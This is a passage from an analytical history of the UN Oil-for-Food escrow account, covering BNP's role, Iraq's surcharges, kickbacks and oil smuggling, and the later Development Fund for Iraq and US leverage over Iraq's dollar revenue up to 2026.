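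In March 2002 ACTEC gave BNP written authority to use its name and gave up all its rights to the oil and the proceeds of its sale. Glencore took responsibility for the purchase and paid for it from its own credit line at BNP. In its instructions, Glencore told BNP three times to keep Glencore's name out of the documents, and asked it to include the UN-required clause that the letter of credit was "not assignable and not transferable". BNP issued the letter in ACTEC's name and signed the shipping documents over to Glencore.

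The full official price reached the main account. Some days later ACTEC began paying cash to the Iraqi embassy in Moscow. The payments totaled $1.19 million by 26 June, and Iraq credited them as a surcharge on the same contract.

The ban on assignment was meant to protect the account's income. Bishopric told the inquiry that if an oil sale passed through several companies, each wanting a profit, less would be left for the account. In this sale, ACTEC, the Communist Party and Glencore all had a financial interest. If the UN had seen Glencore's name, it would have learned that the buyer it had approved had given up the oil, and it would have had good reason to ask why Iraq had sold the oil to ACTEC. The name would not have proved that anyone paid a surcharge, because ACTEC paid in cash and not through BNP.

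### BNP's defence

BNP told the inquiry it had met its obligations to the UN. Its Geneva staff said that this kind of financing was routine in the oil trade, that the clients had asked for secrecy, and that naming them might have broken Swiss law. The bank thought it did not need to investigate contract holders because the 661 Committee had already vetted them. It also argued that the UN knew about the traders, citing messages to the UN Treasury that mentioned third parties. BNP rejected the allegations when the inquiry's report came out, according to the International Chamber of Commerce's trade news service.

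The argument from Swiss law is weak. BNP could have asked its clients for permission to name them, as it did when the inquiry wanted to interview its Geneva staff. Swiss law also did not prevent the Geneva office from informing its parent company in Paris. And Swiss secrecy could not explain a 2001 case in which BNP's New York branch, which held the main account, issued two letters of credit in the name of a Romanian company, Bulf, for oil that the American company Texaco was financing and controlling. The bank's only evidence that it had told the UN about Texaco's role was a mention of Texaco on one covering document.

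Swiss law could still obstruct the UN in many other cases, since BNP's Geneva offices issued nearly 40 per cent of the letters of credit for oil. Albright had warned against using a Swiss bank partly because Swiss law made oversight difficult, but rejecting Credit Suisse did not keep the oil trade's banking out of Switzerland.

BNP's best argument is that the UN already knew about the middlemen. In February 2001 the oil overseers told the 661 Committee that the contract holders seemed to be intermediaries "not known in the petroleum industry". The UN's lawyers had already told the overseers that they had no authority to enforce the contract's restrictions, though they could inform the committee. The inquiry accepted that the UN shared the blame. But the overseers' warning was general, and BNP knew which trader was behind each letter of credit it issued. It is less clear what the committee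 would have done with the names, since any member could block a decision.

BNP also failed to question payments by its own customers. About $10 million in surcharges passed through their accounts, mostly in Geneva. The inquiry found no evidence that the bank knew these payments were surcharges, although its staff had heard that Iraq was demanding them. Two new customers, Alcon and Fenar, received millions of dollars from the oil trader Taurus and sent at least 95 per cent of it to companies in Lebanon with links to the Iraqi regime, often within days. Alcon and Fenar described the payments as loading and handling fees. Some came to 45 cents a barrel, about nine times what one of their bankers at BNP considered reasonable. None of the staff interviewed could recall the bank refusing a payment.

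### Payments to other companies

BNP also paid money from the main account to companies that the UN had not approved, despite the limits on assigning suppliers' letters of credit. The US House Committee on International Relations, in *The Oil-for-Food Program* (2005), found that BNP's New York office had made at least 400 unauthorised payments to third parties. The payment that sent Al Riyadh's money to a Malaysian trading firm was of this kind. BNP earned fees from this business, and some suppliers' requests included a charge of 0.25 per cent.

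The Volcker inquiry, by contrast, reviewed BNP's transfers for humanitarian goods and found nothing to criticise. The two bodies were probably looking at different things, since a payment could be for the right amount, and for goods that had arrived, but still go to the wrong company. BNP acknowledged making a substantial number of these assignments.

Where the money ended up is much less certain. The House Committee on International Relations said investigators had not established whether the recipients were legitimate companies or fronts for Saddam Hussein's regime, and called for an independent body to examine the bank's role. Some payments may have been innocent, such as a trading company paying the manufacturer of its goods. But suppliers could also use assignments to pay Iraq. Phoenix, a Jordanian supplier, told the Volcker inquiry that it had sometimes arranged for its bank to assign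 part of the money it received from the account to an Iraqi ministry.

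## 1997–2003: how Iraq's government obtained cash outside the account

Iraq's government made money outside the UN's control in three ways. It charged oil buyers secret surcharges. It collected kickbacks from suppliers, who recovered the money by overcharging the account. It also sold oil to neighbouring countries without going through the UN. Volcker and colleagues estimate that Iraq made $10.2 billion in these ways between 1997 and 2003, $8.4 billion of it from smuggled oil.

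The UN's checks on payments and deliveries did not reveal surcharges or kickbacks, and smuggled oil never went through those checks. Because Iraq chose its own buyers and suppliers, it could refuse to deal with companies that would not pay surcharges or kickbacks.

### Surcharges on oil

A buyer could afford a surcharge only if the official price was lower than what the oil was worth. For each barrel:

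*buyer's profit = resale value − official price − surcharge*

In the invented sale of one million barrels at an official price of $20 a barrel, suppose the buyer can resell the oil for $20.80 a barrel after shipping costs. If Iraq demands 30 cents a barrel, the buyer's profit is $20.80 − $20.00 − $0.30 = $0.50 a barrel. The UN receives $20 million, Iraq secretly receives $300,000, and the buyer keeps $500,000.

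If the overseers had insisted on $20.80, the UN would have received another $800,000, and the buyer would have had no profit from which to pay Iraq. The government was still better off with the secret $300,000, because it could spend that money on anything but could never have drawn any of the $800,000 in cash.

Iraq began asking for ten cents a barrel in about August 2000, and many buyers refused. In early November it asked Kofi Annan to allow an open charge of €1.50 a barrel, which buyers would pay into an account chosen by SOMO to cover the cost of running the oil industry, but the Council did not agree. By the end of the month Iraq had raised its secret demand to 50 cents. SOMO proposed low prices for December so that buyers would have room to pay it, but the overseers and the 661 Committee rejected them. Exports stopped for twelve days.

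In January 2001 Iraq cut the surcharge to 25–30 cents, and by June its exports had almost recovered, partly because a small group of trading companies had agreed to pay it. The traders used shell companies to hide their involvement, although BNP often knew who was financing the oil.

The 661 Committee knew about the surcharges too. Newspapers reported them, and the overseers confirmed them through their contacts in the oil industry. The committee let the overseers send buyers a warning but could not agree on anything else. The United States proposed selling only to established, creditworthy companies. Russia, which had more buyers in the programme than any other country, replied that there was not enough evidence of surcharges. In the Security Council, British and French proposals for stricter registration of buyers also failed.

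In October 2001, over Chinese and Russian objections, Britain and the United States began withholding approval of the price until the buyer had loaded the oil, when the overseers could see what it was worth. This left buyers with less profit to share with Iraq, and Iraq's surcharge income fell. Iraq dropped the surcharge in September 2002.

SOMO kept a ledger of the payments. It demanded $263 million from 169 companies and collected $229 million. Thirty-one companies took their oil and paid none of what Iraq asked, ninety paid only part of it, and a few paid a total of $588,800 for oil they never received. More than half the money went to Iraqi accounts at the Jordan National Bank, and $53 million went in cash to the Iraqi embassy in Moscow. The inquiry matched almost 99 per cent of the total to bank statements, embassy receipts or company records, so $229 million is a very reliable measure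 of what the Iraqi state collected.

The Independent Inquiry Committee linked surcharges to the contracts of 139 of the 248 companies that bought oil. It cautioned that a listed company did not necessarily know about the payment, since an agent or a later buyer may have made it. The $229 million in surcharges was 0.36 per cent of the $64.2 billion of oil sold under the programme. In the two years when Iraq was collecting surcharges, they came to less than 1 per cent of sales.

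### The cost of cheap oil

Two economists estimated the payments from oil prices instead of Iraqi records. Hsieh and Moretti (2006), in *Did Iraq Cheat the United Nations?*, compared Iraqi oil with close substitutes, both before and during the programme:

*underpricing = price gap during the programme − price gap before it*

Suppose Iraqi oil had normally sold for $1 a barrel less than a similar crude, but sold for $2.50 less under the programme. The underpricing would be $1.50 a barrel. Subtracting the usual $1 gap removes the effect of lasting differences between the two oils, such as quality.

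Their central estimate is that Iraq collected $1.3 billion in bribes by underpricing its oil, or 2 per cent of oil revenue. That is more than five times the inquiry's figure for surcharges. They also found that Iraq underpriced its oil more when the market was volatile and cheating was harder to detect, and less after the UN limited its power to set prices. This is good evidence that Iraq underpriced its oil deliberately, because a decline in the oil's quality would not have followed market volatility.

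The higher estimate is larger partly because it covers the whole programme, while SOMO recorded surcharges only from late 2000 to 2002 and some buyers never paid them. Spread over all 3.4 billion barrels, $1.3 billion is 38 cents a barrel, not far above the surcharge Iraq was demanding in 2001. An estimate based on prices can also include payments that no Iraqi office recorded.

But oil can be cheap for reasons other than bribery. Volcker and colleagues note that Iraq probably had to offer a discount to attract buyers at first, that the Council renewed the programme for only 180 days at a time, and that the quality of Iraqi oil reportedly declined. Estimating bribes from underpricing also requires an assumption about how the buyer and Baghdad split the gain from a cheap barrel, because prices don't show this.

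The inquiry's price comparison suggests Baghdad's share was small. In April 2001, Iraq's Basrah Light was selling in North America for over $4 a barrel less than Mars, a similar crude. Even if $2 of this was a normal difference between the two oils, the rest was more than six times the surcharge. Most of it went to traders and middlemen.

Some of those middlemen were people Iraq wanted to reward. From 1998 it gave politicians, journalists, lobbyists and others "allocations" of oil, which they passed to a trading company for a commission. The recipients included Sevan, the programme's head. The inquiry estimates that Iraq underpriced this oil by about $130 million to cover the commissions, assuming ten cents a barrel on 1.3 billion barrels. Iraq also favoured companies from Russia, France and China, because those countries were more sympathetic to ending the sanctions than the other permanent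 members of the Council. It stopped selling directly to almost all American companies in 1998, although about 36 per cent of its oil still ended up in the United States.

Heaton, in *Oil for What?* (2005), found that Security Council members received more of the underpriced contracts, and more valuable ones, and that countries receiving them tended to vote in Iraq's favour. He warned that it may never be possible to prove that Iraq traded oil for votes. Iraq may instead have been rewarding governments that already agreed with it.

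The inquiry's $229 million is the better estimate of the cash that reached Baghdad because it is based on records of individual payments. Hsieh and Moretti's figure is more useful as a warning that a ledger may be incomplete. Volcker and colleagues acknowledged allegations that Iraqi officials took money for themselves, but found no evidence that they took enough to change the overall picture.

### Kickbacks on goods

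With imports, Iraq did not need the account to pay too little, as it had with oil. It needed the account to pay too much. A supplier that agreed to a kickback simply added it to the contract:

*contract price = supplier's price × (1 + kickback rate)*

Suppose a firm is willing to sell Iraq water pumps for $5 million, and the ministry demands a 10 per cent kickback. The firm raises the contract price to $5.5 million. The escrow account pays the firm that amount, and the firm passes $500,000 to the ministry and keeps the $5 million it would have earned on an honest sale.

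The kickback is 10 per cent of the firm's price but only 9.1 per cent of what the account pays, because that amount includes the kickback. The inquiry seems to have allowed for this, since it found an average rate of 10.21 per cent but estimated kickbacks of $731.6 million on $7.9 billion of contracts, which is 9.3 per cent.

Iraq disguised the payments as fees for services. In June 1999 it began charging suppliers for transport from the port of Umm Qasr to cities such as Baghdad, based on the weight, volume or quantity of the goods. The Iraqi government should have paid for this transport itself, and the fees were far higher than the actual cost. In August 2000 Vice-President Taha Yassin Ramadan ordered ministries to also collect an "after-sales-service" fee on their contracts. By the end of that year, suppliers generally had to agree to pay at least 10 per cent to win a contract, and they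 received no services for the money.

The supplier and the ministry set out the fee in a separate agreement that they did not send to the UN. The inquiry collected more than 1,600 of these agreements. Iraqi officials told investigators they were only reclaiming money that belonged to Iraq.

According to the Independent Inquiry Committee's final report, Iraq collected $1.55 billion in kickbacks, made up of $1.02 billion in after-sales fees and $0.53 billion in transport fees. The report linked kickbacks to the contracts of 2,253 of the 3,614 companies that sold goods to Iraq. The kickbacks equalled 4.5 per cent of the $34.5 billion of goods sold, but that average includes the years before Iraq charged the fees. The after-sales fee affected contracts worth $13.8 billion, and Iraq collected about 7.7 per cent of their value, according to the inquiry's slightly higher estimate from September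 2005.

These figures are less certain than the figure for surcharges. Many ministries had not kept detailed records, and the inquiry found evidence that only about $200 million of the after-sales fees had been paid. It estimated the rest from the rates Iraq charged on other contracts and how often suppliers had paid. For transport, it had bank statements for Iraq's state port company showing $919 million in kickbacks, but they did not separate the two kinds of fee, so investigators divided that sum using the proportions in two other Iraqi documents. The overall total could therefore be well off, but the side agreements and Ramadan's order leave little doubt that the scheme was official policy.

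The account failed to stop the kickbacks mainly because nobody effectively controlled the price of goods. An oil overseer could compare Iraqi crude with a published price, but there is no published price for a custom-built pump. Bulk goods were easier to check. Volcker and colleagues compared what the programme paid for one widely traded commodity with its market price plus the cost of sea freight:

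| Period | Market price plus freight ($ per tonne) | Price paid ($ per tonne) | Excess |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| November 1998 – May 1999 | 111 | 127 | 14% |
| June – December 2000 | 106 | 172 | 62% |
| From December 2002 | 133 | 293 | 120% |

By early 2003 the account was paying more than twice the expected price for these goods. The inquiry thought the two fees were too small to explain the gap, and suggested that Iraq may have overpaid to keep suppliers who were uneasy about the kickbacks. If so, the programme lost far more on the goods than Baghdad gained, as it did with oil.

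Companies had complained about demands for kickbacks as early as 1997, but the 661 Committee did not discuss them until the first half of 2001. That March the United States proposed ways to limit kickbacks, but the committee never seriously considered them. In April Britain identified fifteen contract applications with suspicious clauses, and the UN approved all but one. In 2001 and 2002 Sevan's office sent the committee at least seventy reports from its customs experts questioning contract prices. Members apparently put only one of those contracts on hold over its price.

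By contrast, the United States placed holds on billions of dollars' worth of goods with suspected military uses. Committee members reviewed contracts to control which goods Iraq could import, and few seem to have thought of the price as a security problem, although an inflated price on a civilian contract gave the government money to spend on weapons elsewhere. Sevan made this worse by withholding evidence of kickbacks from the committee.

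### Oil sold to neighbouring countries

Most of the smuggling was trade between governments. Jordan, Syria, Turkey and Egypt bought Iraqi oil at a discount under agreements called protocols, and paid partly in goods. The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that searched for weapons programmes after the 2003 invasion, found that Syria and Turkey paid about $6 a barrel less than the official Oil-for-Food price.

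Under the agreement with Syria, 60 per cent of the money went into an account that Iraq could use to buy goods from or through Syria, and Iraq received the rest in cash. If the official price was $20 a barrel, Syria would pay $14, of which $5.60 was cash. If Iraq had sold the same barrel through the programme, it would have received no cash and, after December 2000, about $11.80 of approved goods for the centre and south. No UN committee reviewed what Iraq bought with the other $8.40, and the Iraq Survey Group found that Syria was more willing than any other neighbour to let military goods through.

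Oil smuggling grew during the programme. Volcker and colleagues estimate that Iraq had 26 million barrels available to smuggle in 1995 and about 150 million in both 2001 and 2002. Much of the growth came after November 2000, when Iraq and Syria reopened a pipeline that had been closed since the early 1980s.

From January 2000, Iraq sold 326 million barrels of crude to its neighbours and private buyers outside the programme for $5.3 billion. It could have sold this oil legally under the programme, which had no ceiling on sales after 1999, for $7.1 billion. None of the $5.3 billion went into the account, so the account lost the full $7.1 billion, including about a quarter that would have gone to the Compensation Commission. The inquiry gives the loss to the account as only the difference between the two sums, $1.78 billion.

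Estimates of what Iraq earned from smuggling vary, partly because they cover different periods. In billions of dollars:

| Buyer | Volcker and colleagues, 1991–96 | Volcker and colleagues, 1997–2003 | Iraq Survey Group, 1990–2003 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jordan | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Syria | – | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Turkey | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Egypt and private buyers | – | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| **Total** | **2.6** | **8.4** | **9.2** |

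The Iraq Survey Group's last two figures come from subtracting its other estimates from its total for all illicit income, $10.9 billion.

Volcker and colleagues' total of $11 billion for the whole sanctions period is $1.8 billion higher than the Iraq Survey Group's, and almost all of the difference is in the figures for Jordan. The Iraq Survey Group did not have complete Iraqi data on that trade, and for 1996 to 1998 it relied on the levels that Iraq and Jordan had announced. Volcker's staff had more detailed sales figures, which SOMO supplied in 2005. Those figures come only from the Iraqi side, because Jordan, Syria and Turkey did not answer repeated requests for their data.

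The US General Accounting Office, the congressional watchdog now called the Government Accountability Office, estimated in 2004 that Iraq had earned $5.7 billion from smuggling between 1997 and 2002. The inquiry put the figure for the same years at $7.6 billion. For surcharges and kickbacks together, the Office's estimate was $4.4 billion, more than twice the inquiry's. These differences partly cancel, so the two totals are closer than the figures for each category. The inquiry's breakdown is more reliable because the inquiry had records from Iraqi ministries that earlier investigators lacked.

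These figures are the value of the oil, not the cash Iraq received. Of the $8.4 billion from the programme years, Iraq had received only $3.2 billion in cash. The rest was mostly goods, plus some money that buyers may still have owed when the war began.

### What Council members knew

Jordan depended on Iraqi oil and repeatedly asked the Council for permission to import it under Article 50 of the UN Charter, which lets a country consult the Council if sanctions on another country cause it special economic problems. The Council never formally approved the imports, but in May 1991 the 661 Committee "took note" of them. This ambiguous phrase gave Jordan enough cover to buy nearly $6 billion of oil over the sanctions period. The Council made no real effort to monitor the trade or the goods Jordan sent in return.

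Turkey asked for similar permission in 1996. The committee postponed its decision for several years and then removed the request from its agenda, although it knew from widespread reports that oil was crossing Turkey's border with Iraq. In 1999 the Netherlands and Britain tried to bring this trade into the programme but did not get enough support from other members. Turkey signed its own agreement with Iraq in January 2000.

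The United States tolerated the trade with Jordan and Turkey but objected to Syria's. Russia and France were reluctant to act against Syria. After the pipeline reopened, the committee could not even agree to send Syria a letter asking about it. In 2002 Syria joined the Council, which gave it a veto in the committee.

In mid-2001 Britain and the United States proposed new arrangements to control all of Iraq's border trade. China, France and Russia opposed them, as did Iraq's neighbours, which were by then used to trading freely. It was also hard to demand that Syria stop a trade that the committee had let Jordan carry on for ten years.

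The Council did better at sea, where an American-led naval force patrolling the Persian Gulf reduced smuggling with help from Iran and pressure from the committee's chairmen. Countries could stop the trade where they were willing to, but they mostly chose not to along Jordan's and Turkey's borders.

### How much this weakened the control

Between 1997 and 2003 Iraq exported about $72.6 billion of oil, including what it smuggled. Its illicit income was $10.2 billion, or 14 per cent of that value. The government received about 7 per cent in illicit cash, with $1.8 billion from surcharges and kickbacks and $3.2 billion from smuggling. Having so little cash from its exports was a severe restriction for the government of an oil state. The inquiry credits the programme with helping to prevent Iraq from acquiring weapons of mass destruction.

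But the government could spend the $5 billion in cash as it liked. The Iraq Survey Group reports that the budget of the Military Industrialization Commission, a key agency for illicit purchasing, rose from $7.8 million in 1996 to $500 million in 2003. Iraq also built palaces and mosques and bought conventional military equipment. The account helped the government indirectly by paying for the food ration, which relieved the economic pressure that had threatened the regime in 1995. The government also diverted some goods bought through the account. For example, civilian ministries bought trucks and passed them to military and intelligence bodies that could not buy from the programme.

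Before the programme, from 1991 to 1996, smuggling gave Iraq's government about $220 million in cash a year. From 1997 to 2003 its cash income from all three sources averaged about $800 million a year. Much of the increase came from the Syrian pipeline, so the account was not responsible for all of it. But selling oil through the UN was a less strict way to keep money from Saddam Hussein than the embargo alone, and the Council accepted this in order to feed Iraqis.

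The programme controlled most of Iraq's revenue, but this is weaker evidence of control over weapons than it seems, because a government can buy missile parts with less than 14 per cent of its oil income. If the Council mainly wanted to limit Iraq's military spending, it should have judged the account by the amount of uncontrolled cash rather than the share of revenue that passed through the UN.

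Strict price checks on the oil and goods traded through the account could at most have prevented the $1.8 billion in surcharges and kickbacks, less than a fifth of Iraq's illicit income. To stop the rest, the governments on the 661 Committee would have had to enforce the sanctions against Iraq's neighbours, including those allied with them.

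## 2003–2026: the Development Fund for Iraq and the account in New York

On 17 March 2003, two days before the United States and its allies went to war with Iraq, Secretary-General Kofi Annan ordered UN staff out of the country and the programme stopped. The account still held billions of dollars for Iraqi civilians, but its rules relied on the government in Baghdad to order the goods, and that government fell within weeks.

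### Emergency powers

On 28 March, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1472 (2003)* gave the Secretary-General, for 45 days, many of the powers that Iraq had held under the 1996 memorandum. He could decide which of Iraq's contracts were most urgent, tell suppliers to speed up or divert shipments, and renegotiate contracts and their letters of credit, regardless of the distribution plans. He could also move delivery and inspection points outside Iraq. If existing contracts could not supply essential medical items, he could buy them himself with the 661 Committee's approval.

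The resolution also let the UN spend money inside Iraq on local produce, milling and transport. UN officials and Baghdad had discussed such a "cash component" for years without agreeing on who would monitor it. The Council approved it in a single sub-paragraph now that UN officials, rather than Saddam Hussein's ministries, would do the spending.

The preamble cites the Fourth Geneva Convention, under which an occupying power must secure food and medicine for the population as far as its means allow, but Iraq's own oil money continued to pay for much of both. The Council later extended the emergency powers to 3 June.

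### Closing the programme

On 22 May 2003 the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1483* by fourteen votes to none, with Syria not taking part. The resolution lifted the civilian sanctions and gave the UN until 21 November to close the programme and hand what remained to the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), the occupation government led by the American diplomat Paul Bremer.

UN staff, the CPA and Iraqi officials first had to decide which of the old government's purchases Iraq still needed. The United Nations' *Report of the Board of Auditors* (2006) records that they kept 3,060 contracts worth $6.2 billion, including 415 that the account had previously lacked the money to fund. They set aside 2,199 funded contracts, about 45 per cent of all those the account had funded. Of these, 762 were of questionable use, and 709 had little left to deliver and a supplier who seemed to have lost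 interest. The other 728 were initially kept but later removed.

The UN let the letters of credit for those contracts expire and left a future Iraqi government to decide whether to end the contracts. The UN Treasury told the auditors that it never learned what Iraq had decided.

A letter of credit normally lapses on its expiry date, which releases the collateral. For this programme, BNP kept each credit on its books until the UN Treasury had checked that no extension, delivery or arrival document was pending. At the end of 2004, 331 credits worth $403 million were at least three months past expiry but still had cash held against them. The auditors objected that this delayed the return of money to Iraq. UN officials replied that some suppliers had valid claims, that the Iraqi authorities had asked to keep some credits open, and that Iraq's central bank was slow to confirm deliveries.

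Iraq's central bank had replaced the independent inspectors in confirming that goods had arrived. Since any money the UN did not pay to suppliers would go to Iraq, the change gave Iraq a financial reason not to confirm deliveries. At the end of 2006, 310 credits remained, and for 184 of them, worth over $182 million, suppliers had claimed delivery but Iraq had not confirmed it. Members of the UN Security Council later expressed "concern and disappointment" at the slow paperwork. The delays do not prove bad faith, because Iraqi ministries were working through an insurgency.

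BNP had issued 20,435 letters of credit worth about $44 billion over the life of the programme. The United Nations reported that by mid-2007 suppliers had received about $37 billion and $711 million was outstanding. The remaining $6 billion or so had presumably lapsed or been cancelled.

### The $9.2 billion

As outstanding commitments shrank, the UN transferred the spare money in the escrow account to the Development Fund for Iraq, which Resolution 1483 had created to receive the country's oil revenue. It sent the first $1 billion on 28 May 2003, six days after the resolution passed. By the end of 2004, the Board of Auditors counted twelve transfers totalling $9.228 billion. About $8.1 billion of this arrived while the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA) controlled the fund.

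The main account supplied $5.3 billion, the northern account $3.7 billion and the administration account $0.2 billion. The northern transfers make up most of the gap between the north's share of oil sales and what the UN spent there. Money the Council had reserved for the Kurdish-run provinces went into a national fund under American direction.

### How the Development Fund worked

The fund received 95 per cent of Iraq's new oil revenue, and the other 5 per cent went to the Compensation Commission. It also took in the old government's assets, which states had to freeze and hand over. The fund formally belonged to Iraq's central bank, but its money was kept at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the branch of the US central bank that holds accounts for foreign governments.

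The CPA decided how to spend the fund's money, "in consultation with" an interim Iraqi administration. Resolution 1483 named broad purposes, such as relief, reconstruction and the costs of civil government, and required transparency. No committee reviewed contracts, and no bank withheld payment until delivery was proven. A board of mostly American officials in Baghdad recommended spending, and Bremer approved it. The fund could also pay salaries in cash, which the main Oil-for-Food account never could. The CPA dissolved itself on 28 June 2004. After that, under Resolution 1546, only the Iraqi government could direct payments.

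Iraq still owed large debts from Saddam Hussein's time, so the Council gave the fund, and Iraqi oil until its first sale, immunity from creditors. On the day of the vote, President George W. Bush signed Executive Order 13303, which gave the same protection in American courts. The Council intended the immunity to be temporary, to give Iraq time to restructure its debts, but kept renewing it until 2011.

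The International Advisory and Monitoring Board provided outside oversight, with members from the UN, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the Arab Fund for Economic and Social Development. It approved the fund's auditors and read their reports, but it could not stop a payment. It first met in December 2003, when the CPA had been spending the fund's money for half a year.

### What auditors found

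KPMG, the board's auditor, reported in 2004 that Iraq had no meters to measure how much oil it was extracting and exporting. It also criticised weak bookkeeping in the Iraqi ministries and contracts that the CPA had awarded without competition.

The best-known finding came in January 2005 from Stuart Bowen, the US inspector general for Iraq's reconstruction. He concluded that the CPA had lacked adequate controls over $8.8 billion that it gave to Iraqi ministries from the fund. In one case the payroll listed 8,206 guards, but officials could confirm only 602. Bremer replied that the auditors assumed Western-style budgeting and accounting could be introduced immediately during a war.

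Bremer had a point about the ministries, which had to keep paying civil servants with whatever systems they had. But his reply does not explain why the CPA did so little checking of its own when the Council had required transparency. Bowen found that the CPA could not show what had become of the $8.8 billion, not that anyone had stolen it. In 2010 he reported a similar problem at the US Defense Department, which could not properly account for $8.7 billion of the $9.1 billion in reconstruction money it had received from the fund.

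Under the UN program, BNP had a document for every shipment and still paid inflated prices. The CPA could spend far faster, and on things Iraqis needed, such as wages. But it left too few records for anyone to measure the losses, so it is impossible to say which arrangement wasted more.

### December 2010 and the last of the account

On 15 December 2010 the Council adopted three resolutions that ended most of the special arrangements. Resolution 1957 lifted the remaining weapons restrictions. Resolution 1956 set 30 June 2011 as the end date for the Development Fund's arrangements, including the immunity and the monitoring board. The Iraqi government took over the money and its oversight on 1 July 2011, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council Statement on Development Fund for Iraq*.

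Resolution 1958 closed the Oil-for-Food account. It passed with fourteen votes in favour and an abstention by France, which wanted further financial guarantees (United Nations, 2010). The UN kept $20 million for winding up the programme and up to $131 million, for six years, to protect itself and its contractors against legal claims. About $650 million was due back to Iraq, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet UN Security Council High Level Meeting Iraq* (2010).

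In December 2016 the Council let the UN hold the leftover money for six more months (United Nations, 2016). Iraq Business News' *Iraq "Fully Implements" Chapter VII, Oil-for-Food Program* (2017) reports that the final transfer from the administrative account was $14,283,565. The Council then declared every measure under the programme complete in Resolution 2390. By then, more than fourteen years had passed since Iraq's last oil shipment, more than twice as long as the six years and three months of oil sales.

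### Why the oil money stayed in New York

No UN resolution has required Iraq to keep its oil revenue in the United States since July 2011, but Iraq still does. The Development Fund for Iraq is now an account of the Central Bank of Iraq at the New York Fed, according to *Explainer-How the US controls Iraq's oil revenues* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report of 30 September 2026. Oil provides about 90 per cent of Iraq's state budget.

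Iraqi officials told Reuters that the arrangement gives other countries confidence in how Iraq manages its oil income, makes it easier to get dollars for imports, and protects the money from creditors and lawsuits. It also helps the government resist Iran-allied groups that want fewer curbs on dollars.

The argument about lawsuits is weaker than it was. Shafaq News' *Iraq's oil revenues under US financial guard 23 years after invasion* (2026) points out that President Obama ended the special protection against seizure in 2014. Since then, presidents have renewed the national emergency declared in 2003, most recently in May 2026, but not that protection. American law also gives foreign central banks' reserves some immunity, which does not depend on the emergency.

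Mohammed Al-Hasani, a financial expert, told Shafaq News that the money remains Iraq's and that the United States has never seized central bank deposits held at the Fed. But in 2022 President Biden blocked about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank held there. Nawar Al-Saadi, an economics professor, told the same outlet that the more important question is why Iraq still depends on outside protection for its assets.

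Iraq could in principle ask its customers to pay elsewhere, but it would still need dollars and a bank willing to handle them against American wishes.

### Pressure in 2025 and 2026

The most drastic way the United States can use this dependence is to block the account itself. When Iraq asked American troops to leave in 2020, the United States reportedly threatened to block the account, and Iraq backed down.

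It can also decide which Iraqi banks may deal in dollars. Private banks used to bid for dollars at daily auctions run by the central bank. Iraq ended the auctions at the start of 2025 under pressure from US officials, who believed some of the dollars were reaching Iran. Later that year the United States sanctioned Iraqi banks and individuals it accused of laundering money for Iran.

The third lever is the supply of banknotes, which the United States flies to Baghdad and deducts from Iraq's own balance. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, the US stopped a shipment of about $500 million and suspended part of its security cooperation with Iraq. Kalaycı (2026), in *ABD, Irak'a Dolar Sevkiyatını Durdurdu*, describes this as pressure over attacks by Iran-backed militias. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration resumes transfer of US dollars to Iraq*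 cites an Iraqi Kurdish official who attributed it to the militias' dollar smuggling.

Shipments had resumed by early July. Mahmoud (2026), in *US resumes dollar shipments to Iraq after months-long suspension, official says*, links the resumption to the new prime minister, Ali Al-Zaidi, who had prioritized disarming the militias and fighting corruption and had appointed a new central bank governor.

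*US Dollar Shipments to Iraq "are a Molehill, not a Mountain"* (Tabaqchali, 2026), an article for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that the shipments matter little. That is true relative to Iraq's reserves, since $500 million is about 0.6 per cent of the $81 billion that the central bank reported at the start of November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. But a shortage of notes raises the street price of the dollar, which ordinary Iraqis notice, and a government that depends on the bank that sends the notes for its whole budget has to take even a small stoppage as a warning.

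Al-Zaidi's government has mostly responded by cooperating and asking for more cash. In Shafaq News' *Iraq seeks $2.5B in dollar shipments, PM says*, he says that monthly cash supplies have risen from $140 million to $500 million and that he wants more than $1 billion. During a visit to the United States in July, he promised to disarm the militias by 30 September, but in September he moved the date to June 2027. He has not reported any cut in cash supplies as a result.

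On 15 October the US Treasury sanctioned another bank, the Baghdad-based International Development Bank, accusing it of giving Iran access to dollars. The bank rejected the accusations. A week later, Shafaq News' *CBI bars sanctioned Iraqi bank from dollar transactions* reported that Iraq's central bank had barred the bank from dealing in dollars "in any form". But The National's *US imposes Iran-related sanctions on Iraq Development Bank* (2026) says that Iraq had already banned the bank from dollar transactions in 2024. If so, the first ban was either incomplete or poorly enforced.

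Banned banks, at least, now have a written procedure for reinstatement. Under a plan the US Treasury outlined in July, the central bank must first carry out reforms. Each bank must then pass an outside audit of its compliance, find a qualified investor and meet international standards. In October the Treasury lifted restrictions on some Iraqi currency exchange firms, and Khaberni's *الخزانة الأمريكية ترفع القيود عن شركات صرافة عراقية* reports an understanding that seven banks may resume foreign transfers in currencies other than the dollar. The consulting firm Oliver Wyman is assessing the banks' reforms, but the Treasury will decide what happens next.

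### A committee's rules and one government's leverage

| | The account, 1996–2003 | Development Fund under the CPA, 2003–2004 | Iraq's account in New York, since 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the spending | Iraq, from an approved plan | The CPA | Iraq |
| Who could block money | Any member of the 661 Committee, contract by contract | The CPA | The US government |
| Written conditions | Resolutions, memorandum and committee procedures | Broad purposes | None for the account; a plan for banned banks |
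| Outside audit | UN auditors | International board | None required by the UN |
| How it ends | Council decision | Council decision | No agreed end |

Iraq has far more freedom over its budget than it had under Oil-for-Food. It can pay salaries, build roads or buy weapons without asking a committee. The United States interferes less in daily spending than the 661 Committee did, but it can press Iraq on more subjects, including troops, militias and banks, and can change its demands as its priorities change. The committee could block the purchase of a pump, but it could not release money for wheat in return for a new central bank governor.

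One government can also act faster than a committee of fifteen. The committee knew about the surcharges for months and agreed on little more than a warning to buyers, whereas the United States stopped a cash shipment without anyone's consent. But Iraq is now less certain of what it must do. Under Oil-for-Food, a supplier could look up which documents BNP needed, and an Iraqi minister could read what the Council wanted, even if its members disagreed about whether Iraq had complied. No published text specifies how many militias Al-Zaidi must disarm, or by when, to be sure of the next shipment. He could move his deadline by nine months, and Washington could stop the cash again, without either breaching an agreement.

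## 2012–2026: controls on the oil money of Iran and Venezuela

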